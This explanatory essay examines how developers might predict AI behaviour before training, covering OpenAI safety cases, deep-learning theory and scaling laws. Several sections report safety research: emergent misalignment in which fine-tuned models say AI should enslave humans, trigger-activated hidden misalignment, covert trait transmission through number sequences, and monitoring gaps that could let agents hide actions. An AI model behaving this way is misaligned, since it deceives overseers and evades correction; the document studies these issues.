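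In 2026, OpenAI began to require more evidence before and during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains why its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it wanted to use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

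To rely on this evidence, OpenAI would have to predict that a larger run wouldn't produce worse behaviour than the smaller ones. That is harder than predicting a score. The scaling laws for reinforcement learning forecast performance on problems like those in training, but not whether a model will be honest or respect limits on its authority. Small runs can reveal a problem in time to fix it, but they are much weaker evidence that a larger run will be free of problems.

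OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years. OpenAI's proposal applies them to training, when the system is still changing.

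OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work.

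A safety case for training requires a prediction that the safeguards will hold against whatever the run produces, though not a forecast of every capability. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Mowshowitz isn't sure that OpenAI's plan would be enough even if the company carried it out fully, though he considers it far better than current practice.

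His doubt seems reasonable given what outsiders have found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. A safety case that assumed complete monitoring would have been wrong whatever the model could do.

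In the third step, Pachocki suggested on 22 November that all developers agree on a capability limit, measured by perplexity and other tests, and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the first limit depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

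One advantage of this plan is that developers need to forecast only the loss, not which capability will appear at which loss. They forecast loss fairly well, though the best forecasts for public models were still typically off by about 4%. An error of that size could make a run planned to stop at 0.72 end at 0.69, within the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. But a developer can measure loss throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit.

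Choosing the limit is harder. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's data, and he expects equal reductions in loss to bring larger gains in capability as models approach that floor. A limit that leaves enough margin today might therefore leave too little later. Developers could also make models much more capable through reasoning and post-training while staying within a limit on loss, so the proposal needs other tests too.

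Critics also question whether anyone could check compliance. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Altman and Brockman also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might play.

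## The case for theory: what can be predicted today without a run

Developers fit curves and test finished models because nobody can yet use a neural network's design, data and training procedure to calculate what it will learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory capable of this is starting to emerge. The parts that exist already save developers some training runs, mostly trial runs for choosing a large model's settings, but they still need the large run itself.

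### A mechanics of learning

Fourteen researchers published the paper in April 2026. They call the theory "learning mechanics" because training moves a model's weights step by step through the space of possible values, much as forces move an object. Researchers know the exact rule for each step and can record every weight, but prediction is hard because billions of weights affect one another.

Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. Simon and colleagues look for similar aggregate quantities in neural networks, such as the loss averaged over many examples. They want numerical predictions that describe typical behavior and that experiments can prove wrong. Much of the older work in machine learning theory instead concerned guarantees that hold even in the worst case.

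They describe five bodies of work, each with parallels in physics:

| Body of work | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases with exact solutions | Networks without nonlinear steps | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits in which a quantity becomes infinite or zero | Infinitely wide networks | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by experiment | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
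| Theories of hyperparameters | Rules for changing the learning rate with width | The number that shows whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent |
| Behaviour common to very different systems | Similar internal representations in different models | Similar behaviour of different materials near a phase transition |

Simon and colleagues expect that building these pieces into a theory of large language models will take considerable time, but they hope partial theories will be useful in the meantime.

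### When a simple network learns each pattern

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear steps between its layers. With two layers, it multiplies the input by one table of weights and then by another. A single layer could compute the same thing, so nobody would build one for practical use. But two layers learn differently from one, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

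Suppose a network has to learn the properties of various living things. The strongest pattern in the data might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Before any training, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can split the data into such patterns and give each one a strength, s. If u is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, then:

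du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

Here t is the number of passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The network starts with a small value of u, which I'll write as u₀, and u grows until it reaches s. Growth is slow at first because each layer affects the output only through the other layer. While both layers' weights are tiny, changing either one makes little difference. As they grow, each layer speeds up the other. The network has learned half of a pattern after this many passes:

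t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a u₀ of one millionth, the network half-learns a pattern of strength 4 after about 1,900 passes and a pattern of strength 1 after about 6,900. It has learned less than 10% of the weaker pattern by pass 5,800 but 90% by pass 8,000. Someone who tested the network only on birds and fish would see a long plateau and then a fairly quick rise. A one-layer network would half-learn both patterns after about 690 passes.

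Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for networks with nonlinear steps, although they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task. The exact solution assumes a very small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and specially arranged starting weights.

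The formula can therefore replace a training run, but only for a network with no practical use. It is mainly useful for explaining how an ability can appear late and quickly without any change in the training. Many realistic networks also learn simple patterns before complicated ones. However, to calculate when a language model will learn to find software flaws, a theorist would need to know which patterns in its data make up that skill and have a similar solution for a nonlinear network.

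### Tuning a large model on a small one

Lourie and colleagues found that poorly tuned small models produce bad forecasts. Large models need good settings too, but developers can't afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times to find the best learning rate. They would like to find it on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

With the usual setup, the best learning rate for a narrow network doesn't carry over to a much wider one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths (units per layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed roughly tenfold across these widths, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest.

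A network with one input, one output and n hidden units shows why:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

The u's are the weights into the n hidden units, and the v's are the weights out of them. In the usual setup, the u's start at a size of about 1 and the v's at about 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the network's error. This changes the output for an input x by θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²)x, which is about θnx, so the same step changes the output about 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256.

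Yang and colleagues instead start the v's at a size of about 1/n and divide the learning rate for the v's by n, which makes the change about θx at any width. They also multiply the learning rate for the u's by n so those weights still have a useful effect on the output. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network wouldn't work, because some layers would then hardly learn.

They found the general rules by asking how to keep every layer learning at a similar pace as width goes to infinity. For Adam, a common optimisation procedure, making a network 16 times wider requires these changes:

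| Weights | Variance of the starting values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the input | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |
| To the output | Divided by 256 | Divided by 16 |

The theory predicts that with these changes, the best underlying settings will stay nearly the same as the network gets wider. In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 that was 16 times wider, with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for GPT-3 retrained with its original settings, and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the retrained model accidentally used a different form of attention (the mechanism that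 relates tokens to one another) and lower numerical precision.

They also tried 256 combinations of settings on a small version of BERT, an older language model. This took about as much compute as pretraining the 350-million-parameter version once, instead of the 256 times needed to try every combination on it. The settings they chose reduced the large model's loss from 1.731 to 1.683, even though its original developers had already tuned it well. When they copied settings to the large model without the new scaling rules, training failed.

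Simon told Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, that people used this technique a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era". He says variants of it are now part of how developers think about scaling up models.

Some settings still don't transfer. Dropout and weight decay help prevent a model from memorising its training data, and the right amount of each depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best variance for the starting weights also transferred poorly between networks with different numbers of layers.

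This method predicts which settings will work well, but not how good the resulting model will be. Yang and colleagues point out that if a small model behaved like the large one after training, there would be no reason to train the large one. The method works because the best settings stop changing at widths where the loss is still improving. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain why this happens, and Simon and colleagues say later work has only begun to explain it.

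### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects what kind of solution training finds. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a different set of weights. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the landscape curves most, or more precisely, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

In a simple valley with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If a is 20 and η is 0.09, this factor is −0.8, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. If η is 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each step ends farther away. The steps approach the bottom only when the curvature is below 2/η.

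Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness usually rises to this boundary, 2/η, and then stays at or just above it, even when training succeeds. In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the boundary at 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to swing more and more widely. About 215 steps later, the loss suddenly rose. Training then recovered, and the loss kept falling over the long run, although it no longer fell at every step. In another run, they reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness rose from about 200 to about 300.

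Theorists have since explained why sharpness stays near the boundary. According to Simon and colleagues, the swings push the weights towards flatter parts of the landscape, which reduces sharpness again. Nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place.

The prediction is very accurate for full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the same boundary across different architectures, datasets and loss functions. But developers almost always use a small batch of examples at each step instead. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness then doesn't settle at a fixed value, although learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) discusses correction factors that extend the rule to small batches and other optimisation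 methods.

This result saves few runs directly. A researcher can use the learning rate to predict a network's eventual sharpness, but not its loss or what it will be able to do. Choosing a learning rate low enough to stay below the boundary isn't a good approach either, because it can slow training. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a higher one. When Imbue asked how a developer should use the result to choose a learning rate, Simon said that was hard to answer because so many other things matter.

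### Why loss might follow a power law

Developers can use the fitted loss formula without knowing why loss follows a power law. With a theory that predicted the formula's exponents, they could calculate how quickly loss falls as data or model size increases, possibly before training any small models.

The geometry of the data may explain why loss follows a power law. Suppose a model makes predictions about a new example from the most similar examples it has seen. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples if they vary in only one way, four times as many if they vary in two ways, and 1,024 times as many if they vary in ten. With D examples that vary in d ways, the gaps shrink in proportion to D^(−1/d). If the model's error depends on the size of the gaps, loss will follow a power law, with a smaller exponent for data that varies in more ways.

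Another possibility is that language requires a huge number of separate skills, a few common and most rare. Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2023. Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed at a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, and that a model learns the common ones first. Once it has learned n skills, the loss from the skills it still lacks is roughly proportional to 1/√n. To cut that loss to a tenth, the model has to learn 100 times as many skills.

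This would help explain why loss is so much easier to predict than capabilities. A model could learn each skill suddenly while the total loss fell smoothly, because any one skill makes only a small difference to the total.

Power laws can also appear without either kind of structure in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found them in models trained on random walks through networks of points. Liu and colleagues showed that power laws can arise from superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has units. Since several causes produce the same kind of curve, we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

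Simon and colleagues therefore consider predicting the exponents the decisive test. They conclude that no framework can yet do this reliably from the data and architecture in realistic settings. Kunin told Imbue that predicting the exponents would be "a huge win for developing more powerful systems".

### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two properties of the text to predict how quickly loss falls with more data. Simon and colleagues cite it as recent progress on this problem.

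The theory assumes that more data mainly helps a model use words farther back in the text. For example, a character's name from several sentences ago may help the model predict the next word. But the statistical relationship between distant words is weak, and in a small dataset it is hard to distinguish from chance.

Cagnetta and colleagues first measured the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which falls roughly as 1/n^b. They then measured how uncertain the next token is given the previous n tokens. This uncertainty approaches a minimum as n grows, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n^γ.

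In a dataset of D tokens, random variation hides correlations weaker than about 1/√D. A model can therefore use tokens up to about D^(1/(2b)) positions back. If it quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss above the minimum is:

L − L_min ∝ D^(−γ/(2b))

The last column below shows how much of that remaining loss would be left after a 100-fold increase in data.

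| Dataset | b | γ | Predicted exponent, γ/(2b) | Share left with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short AI-written stories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 43% |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 52% |

To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models on different amounts of each dataset, and the results matched closely. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range even when the team used all eight data points. On TinyStories, the interval and range overlapped when the team used up to the first 10 of 12 points. The agreement is more impressive because the team didn't adjust the formula to fit these curves.

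But the method still depends on training runs. Researchers can find b by counting tokens, but Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained. A developer would need at least one sufficiently large, well-trained model to do the same. The formula also gives only the exponent, so predicting the actual loss would still require the minimum loss and the constant that multiplies the power law.

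The theory applies only when the amount of data, rather than model size or compute, limits performance. The experiments also tested relationships across only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory works at that scale, and they suggest that an undiscovered architecture might learn from data faster than their formula predicts. If the theory does work at that scale, it could help settle disputes like the one over the Chinchilla constants.

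### What theory can do for a planned run

For now, theory mostly helps developers plan training runs and spend less on them. Hyperparameter transfer lets a developer do most of the tuning on small models. If Cagnetta and colleagues' method works for larger datasets, it could help the developer decide how much data to collect. Both would reduce the number of experiments needed before a large run.

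None of these results predicts a model's score on a benchmark, what it will gain from reinforcement learning, or whether it will stay within its authority, and Simon and colleagues don't claim they do. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place mechanistic interpretability between the two and compare it to biology. Researchers in that field try to identify the mechanisms inside a network that produce its behaviour, usually after training.

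## What a theory would have to explain to predict behaviour without testing

To predict a model's behaviour from its developer's plans, before anyone trains or tests it, a theory would have to predict the model's loss, the skills that come with that loss, the effects of post-training, how the model handles unfamiliar situations, and how it acts as an agent with tools and memory. Of these, researchers know the most about loss and the least about how models act as agents.

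### The loss curve, from data and architecture alone

With a complete theory of loss, a developer could calculate all five constants of the Chinchilla formula before training anything. Cagnetta and colleagues have calculated one exponent for two small datasets, but they used a trained model to measure one of the inputs to the calculation. They think many architectures may share the same exponents and differ in the constant that multiplies the power law.

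Suppose two designs both have an exponent of 0.185, but that constant is 20% higher for one of them. That design would need about 2.7 times as much data to reach the same loss, so a developer who knew only the exponent couldn't tell which one to build.

A good fit to existing curves isn't much evidence for a theory. Barkeshli and colleagues report in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that power laws fit models trained on random walks nearly as well as models trained on language, and sometimes better. They also warn that leaving the minimum loss out of the fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

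In a fair test, theorists would therefore choose a dataset and an architecture that nobody had combined, and publish all the theory's constants before anyone trained models of several sizes to check it. The theory would pass if its prediction errors were no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

### Which skills appear at which loss

The work Lourie and colleagues cite links each loss to a set of capabilities when the training data stay the same, but it doesn't show what those capabilities are.

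*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that models acquire skills in a stable order, and tests this with a set of simple tasks. Models first learned to copy text, then to perform simple operations on strings of characters, find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, followed by multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Models learned tasks that combined several skills after they learned the separate skills.

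This gives some support to the assumption, which Barnett and Thiergart criticised, that weaker precursors appear before dangerous capabilities. But the order in which they appear doesn't show how much warning evaluators would get, because the combined skill might appear after loss falls by another 0.1 or another 0.001.

A developer could test a theory of skills by publishing a list of tasks before a training run, with the loss at which the model should first reach a 50% success rate on each. The list would have to include tasks that no existing model can do. OpenAI's next range of losses, 0.68 to 0.70, would suit this test because Pachocki expects new abilities there but can't name them.

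### What post-training changes

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to new requests.

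It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

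Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They didn't see similar behaviour in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for flaws, for example for teaching. They hypothesise that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. If so, a theory would have to describe what kind of assistant would give such answers, rather than work from the amount of insecure code in a dataset.

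Other researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so it isn't just a side effect of earlier post-training. Stopping the fine-tuning early doesn't look like a simple way to prevent it, because the narrow skill and the broad misalignment develop during overlapping periods of training.

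Researchers disagree about the cause. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a direction in the space of these numbers can correspond to a trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning and are shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

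Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They think it generalises from its training data in the ordinary way, so the effect is strongest on prompts that resemble those data. To measure the resemblance, they recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning and calculated:

d = 1 − (x · μ)/(|x| |μ|)

Here x is the activations for a new prompt, and μ is the average of the activations for the fine-tuning prompts. The distance d is 0 when x and μ point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The team then fine-tuned the models, gave them 822 prompts, and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. Before fine-tuning,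 the average correlation was −0.07.

This comes close to predicting behaviour without the run that causes it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. But the −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer for each setting, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The distance also ranks prompts by likely harm but does not give a rate of harmful answers.

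The two explanations also conflict over how much different cases have in common. When Li and colleagues compared the directions associated with misalignment in versions of one model, those from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model even raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, recurred in every fine-tuned version. One guess is that datasets in similar formats may act on the same parts of a model, while datasets in different formats share only some of those parts.

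Format also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. A little training on good examples had seemed to reverse it quickly, but most of that recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

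A theory would also have to account for pretraining data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models trained on artificial tasks, with different amounts of misaligned data in pretraining. On a hard task, the effects of later narrow fine-tuning spread further in models pretrained on more misaligned data. The ratio of the broad effect to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

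A theory of post-training would need to predict, from a base model and a new dataset, how often the model would give misaligned answers after fine-tuning. It would also need to identify datasets that don't cause misalignment, such as insecure code that a user requested for teaching. Finally, it would need to cover reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

### Which of many solutions a network learns

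Networks with the same loss can follow different rules. Suppose a company trains networks to pick out urgent emails, and every urgent email in its records has a red flag. One network might learn to read the text and another to look for the flag. Both would get full marks on a test drawn from the same records, but only the first would identify an urgent email that somebody forgot to flag.

An enormous number of rules can fit the same examples. If emails differ in ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible kinds. If a company has examples of only 1,000 kinds, almost 17 million (2^24) yes-or-no rules fit them all, because the rules can differ on the other 24. More tests help only if they include some of those missing kinds.

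Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training to favour some rules over others. Many researchers believe that networks favour simple rules, but Simon and colleagues point out that nobody has defined this simplicity precisely except in very specific settings. The simplest rule could mean the one with the shortest program, the smallest circuit or the smallest weights, and these can be different rules. A simple rule can also be a bad one, such as looking for a red flag in an email instead of understanding it.

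There is some evidence that different networks find similar solutions. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Different models' internal representations also tend to become more alike as the models improve, although this depends on how researchers measure similarity. In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a run with similar training loss but better behaviour on other subjects, and found no strong example. If networks reliably arrive at the same kind of solution, theorists have a much easier problem.

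A model that scores well on one set of prompts can behave very differently on another. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce models that are misaligned only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the user's message, so an evaluator who never used the trigger would not see the misalignment. Small changes in wording can matter even without a planted trigger. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changed its meaning, but the harm ratings across versions varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

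Their distance measure didn't reliably predict these changes. A more detailed measure predicted them better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but the team had fitted it to ratings of the fine-tuned models' own answers. A developer would therefore need to fine-tune and test a model before using the measure.

To test a theory of inductive bias, researchers could build a dataset in which two rules always agree, as the text and the flags do in the email example. They would use the theory to predict how many of 100 new networks would follow each rule on inputs where the rules disagree, then train the networks and count how many followed each.

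### How a model acts with tools, memory and other agents

An agent's actions change what it sees next. A command returns a result, a note saved today may affect its work next week, and another agent may reply to its message. Small errors in a forecast of its behaviour can therefore grow. A model with a 0.1% chance of doing something unusual at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. This may lead to a situation its training did not cover, where its behaviour depends on which rule it learned.

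The forecast also has to account for the agent's surroundings, since a better scaffold alone can greatly change what a model achieves, as the Naptime project showed. Many of the tools, stored notes and other agents that the model will work with don't exist yet when a developer plans the pretraining run.

Models can affect one another through data that look harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, which someone reading the numbers would have had little reason to expect.

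Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theory to solve in the next decade, and none of them concerns tools, memory or groups of agents. A fair test would require theorists to predict, before a developer trains its next model, how often that model will exceed its authority in an environment nobody has tried. OpenAI now measures how often models do this by testing them.

### What interpretability could add

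Most questions about behaviour use words such as "deceive" or "authority", which are hard to define mathematically. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of a photograph. People train networks for this because they don't know how to write the formula. Deception is similarly hard to define in a theory about weights and average errors.

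Mechanistic interpretability could help connect the two. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that represent something meaningful, and for circuits, which combine features into a computation. The persona directions are an example. If theorists could calculate how far a planned dataset would shift a model along those directions, and interpretability researchers had measured how such a shift changes its answers, a developer could combine the results to forecast how the trained model would answer.

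But a network contains nothing of this kind before training, when its weights are random, so interpretability can't replace the first pretraining run. Researchers can use it to predict a later stage of training from an earlier one, as Li and colleagues did with activations from before fine-tuning. They might also be able to use it to predict a large model's behaviour from a small model, if the two turn out to represent things in similar ways.

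Theory could help interpretability in return. Simon and colleagues list several assumptions that interpretability researchers often rely on, including that features correspond to directions and that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network. Theorists might show when these assumptions hold. The need for this is clear from the medical-advice model, which became worse when Li and colleagues removed a direction they had found in the insecure-code version.

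### Objections to a theory of deep learning

Many researchers doubt that theory will ever make it possible to predict a model's behaviour without testing it, partly because people have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that the field is now much larger, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. Researchers can also run experiments on networks much more easily than before.

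In *Quick Paper Review*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in response to their paper, the reviewer accepts that some theory will probably emerge but questions how useful or broad it will be. The reviewer thinks theorists have mostly explained facts that people already knew. The main exception is the rules for transferring hyperparameters, which the reviewer argues people could have found by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers have told the reviewer that academic theory hasn't been useful for large language models, which is hard to reconcile with Simon's account of how widely developers use hyperparameter transfer. Even if Simon is right, success in choosing settings for a run gives little reason to expect that theory will forecast behaviour.

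Another objection is that large language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues answer that they hope for useful partial theories, and that identifying the right basic objects can help other fields, as the discovery of atoms did. This is a good answer for someone who wants cheaper training, but it is less helpful for predicting how a model will behave towards its users, because that depends on all the parts together.

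Some critics say that researchers need a theory of data instead. In a comment on the review, one reader argues that the important complexity must be in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have told us so little about frontier models. People can see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the loss functions for the three tasks.

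The reviewer isn't persuaded, and gives three replies:

- Theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and it wasn't useful then either, so its failure now adds little evidence. Researchers had also shown by then that networks can memorise random labels, which means that any explanation of how they generalise must refer to what they are learning.
- Much simpler work has been more productive. Toy models of superposition led to interpretability tools that at least one frontier developer uses.
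- The failure of one kind of theory doesn't show that another will succeed, and there may be no adequate explanation to find.

The reviewer adds that data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues also think researchers need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. Experiments on emergent misalignment support this view. The same insecure code had different effects depending on the request, so the structure of the data clearly matters, but GPT-4.1 also responded differently from weaker models to the same kind of training.

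The last common objection is that a theory of weights is too far from behaviour to be informative. Simon and colleagues accept that people will also need to study models at the levels they compare to biology and psychology. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Simon says that explaining thought from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. The reviewer replies that learning mechanics doesn't try to find the algorithm inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. This objection is the most serious of the four for predicting behaviour, because Simon and colleagues largely accept it.

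### Limits in principle

Some arguments suggest that even a much better theory couldn't predict everything. The oldest comes from the mathematics of computation. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever delete a user's files. Someone could then write a program that runs another program, P, in a sealed environment and deletes the files when P finishes. Checking this new program would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine that for every program, so the checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

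This rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but not correct answers about particular programs or a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". It also doesn't apply directly to a language model with fixed limits on its input and output, because someone could in principle try every input. That is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. An agent that can write programs and run them without a time limit is closer to the case that Turing studied.

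The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them, a property he calls computational irreducibility. If training is like this, nobody can find a network's exact final weights with much less computation than the training itself. But people often don't need that much detail. The Chinchilla formula, for example, estimates a model's loss without predicting its weights.

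Behaviour may be harder to summarise in this way. The reader who argued for a theory of data points out that almost anything can behave like a gas, while the strength of a piece of metal can depend on the details of that piece. Engineers test metal for that reason. Loss seems to be more like the pressure of a gas, but whether a model will deceive a user in an unusual situation may be more like the strength of a piece of metal.

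The third argument concerns systems that are more capable than the person making the prediction. Yudkowsky has long used the example of a chess player facing a much stronger opponent. The weaker player can't predict the opponent's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. But the weaker player can still predict the result. In the Elo system, a player rated D points higher has an expected score of:

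1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above the opponent's has an expected score of about 0.91, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. This forecast doesn't require predicting the moves. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that a model will break into a computer system without knowing how. The forecaster couldn't then give defenders a complete list of attacks to prepare for, but could still forecast how often attacks will succeed.

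The chess forecast works because the opponent is clearly trying to win. A future model's aims are less certain because they depend on which of many possible solutions the network learns.

None of the three arguments rules out predictions of average behaviour, which is what Simon and colleagues hope to achieve. But an accurate average may not be enough for safety. Suppose a theory correctly predicted that a model would exceed its authority in one task in a million. If customers gave the model a billion tasks, there would be about 1,000 incidents, and the developer still wouldn't know which tasks would cause them or how serious they would be.

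## The case that planned runs will matter less: automated research and software changes

Extrapolation, testing and theory all assume there will be a large planned run to predict. Some people expect these runs to become less important, because AI systems could do research much faster than people and improve AI through small experiments and software changes. If they are right, a developer could forecast a training run accurately and still be wrong about what its systems will be able to do by the time the run ends.

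### Why fast researchers might not need large runs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%.

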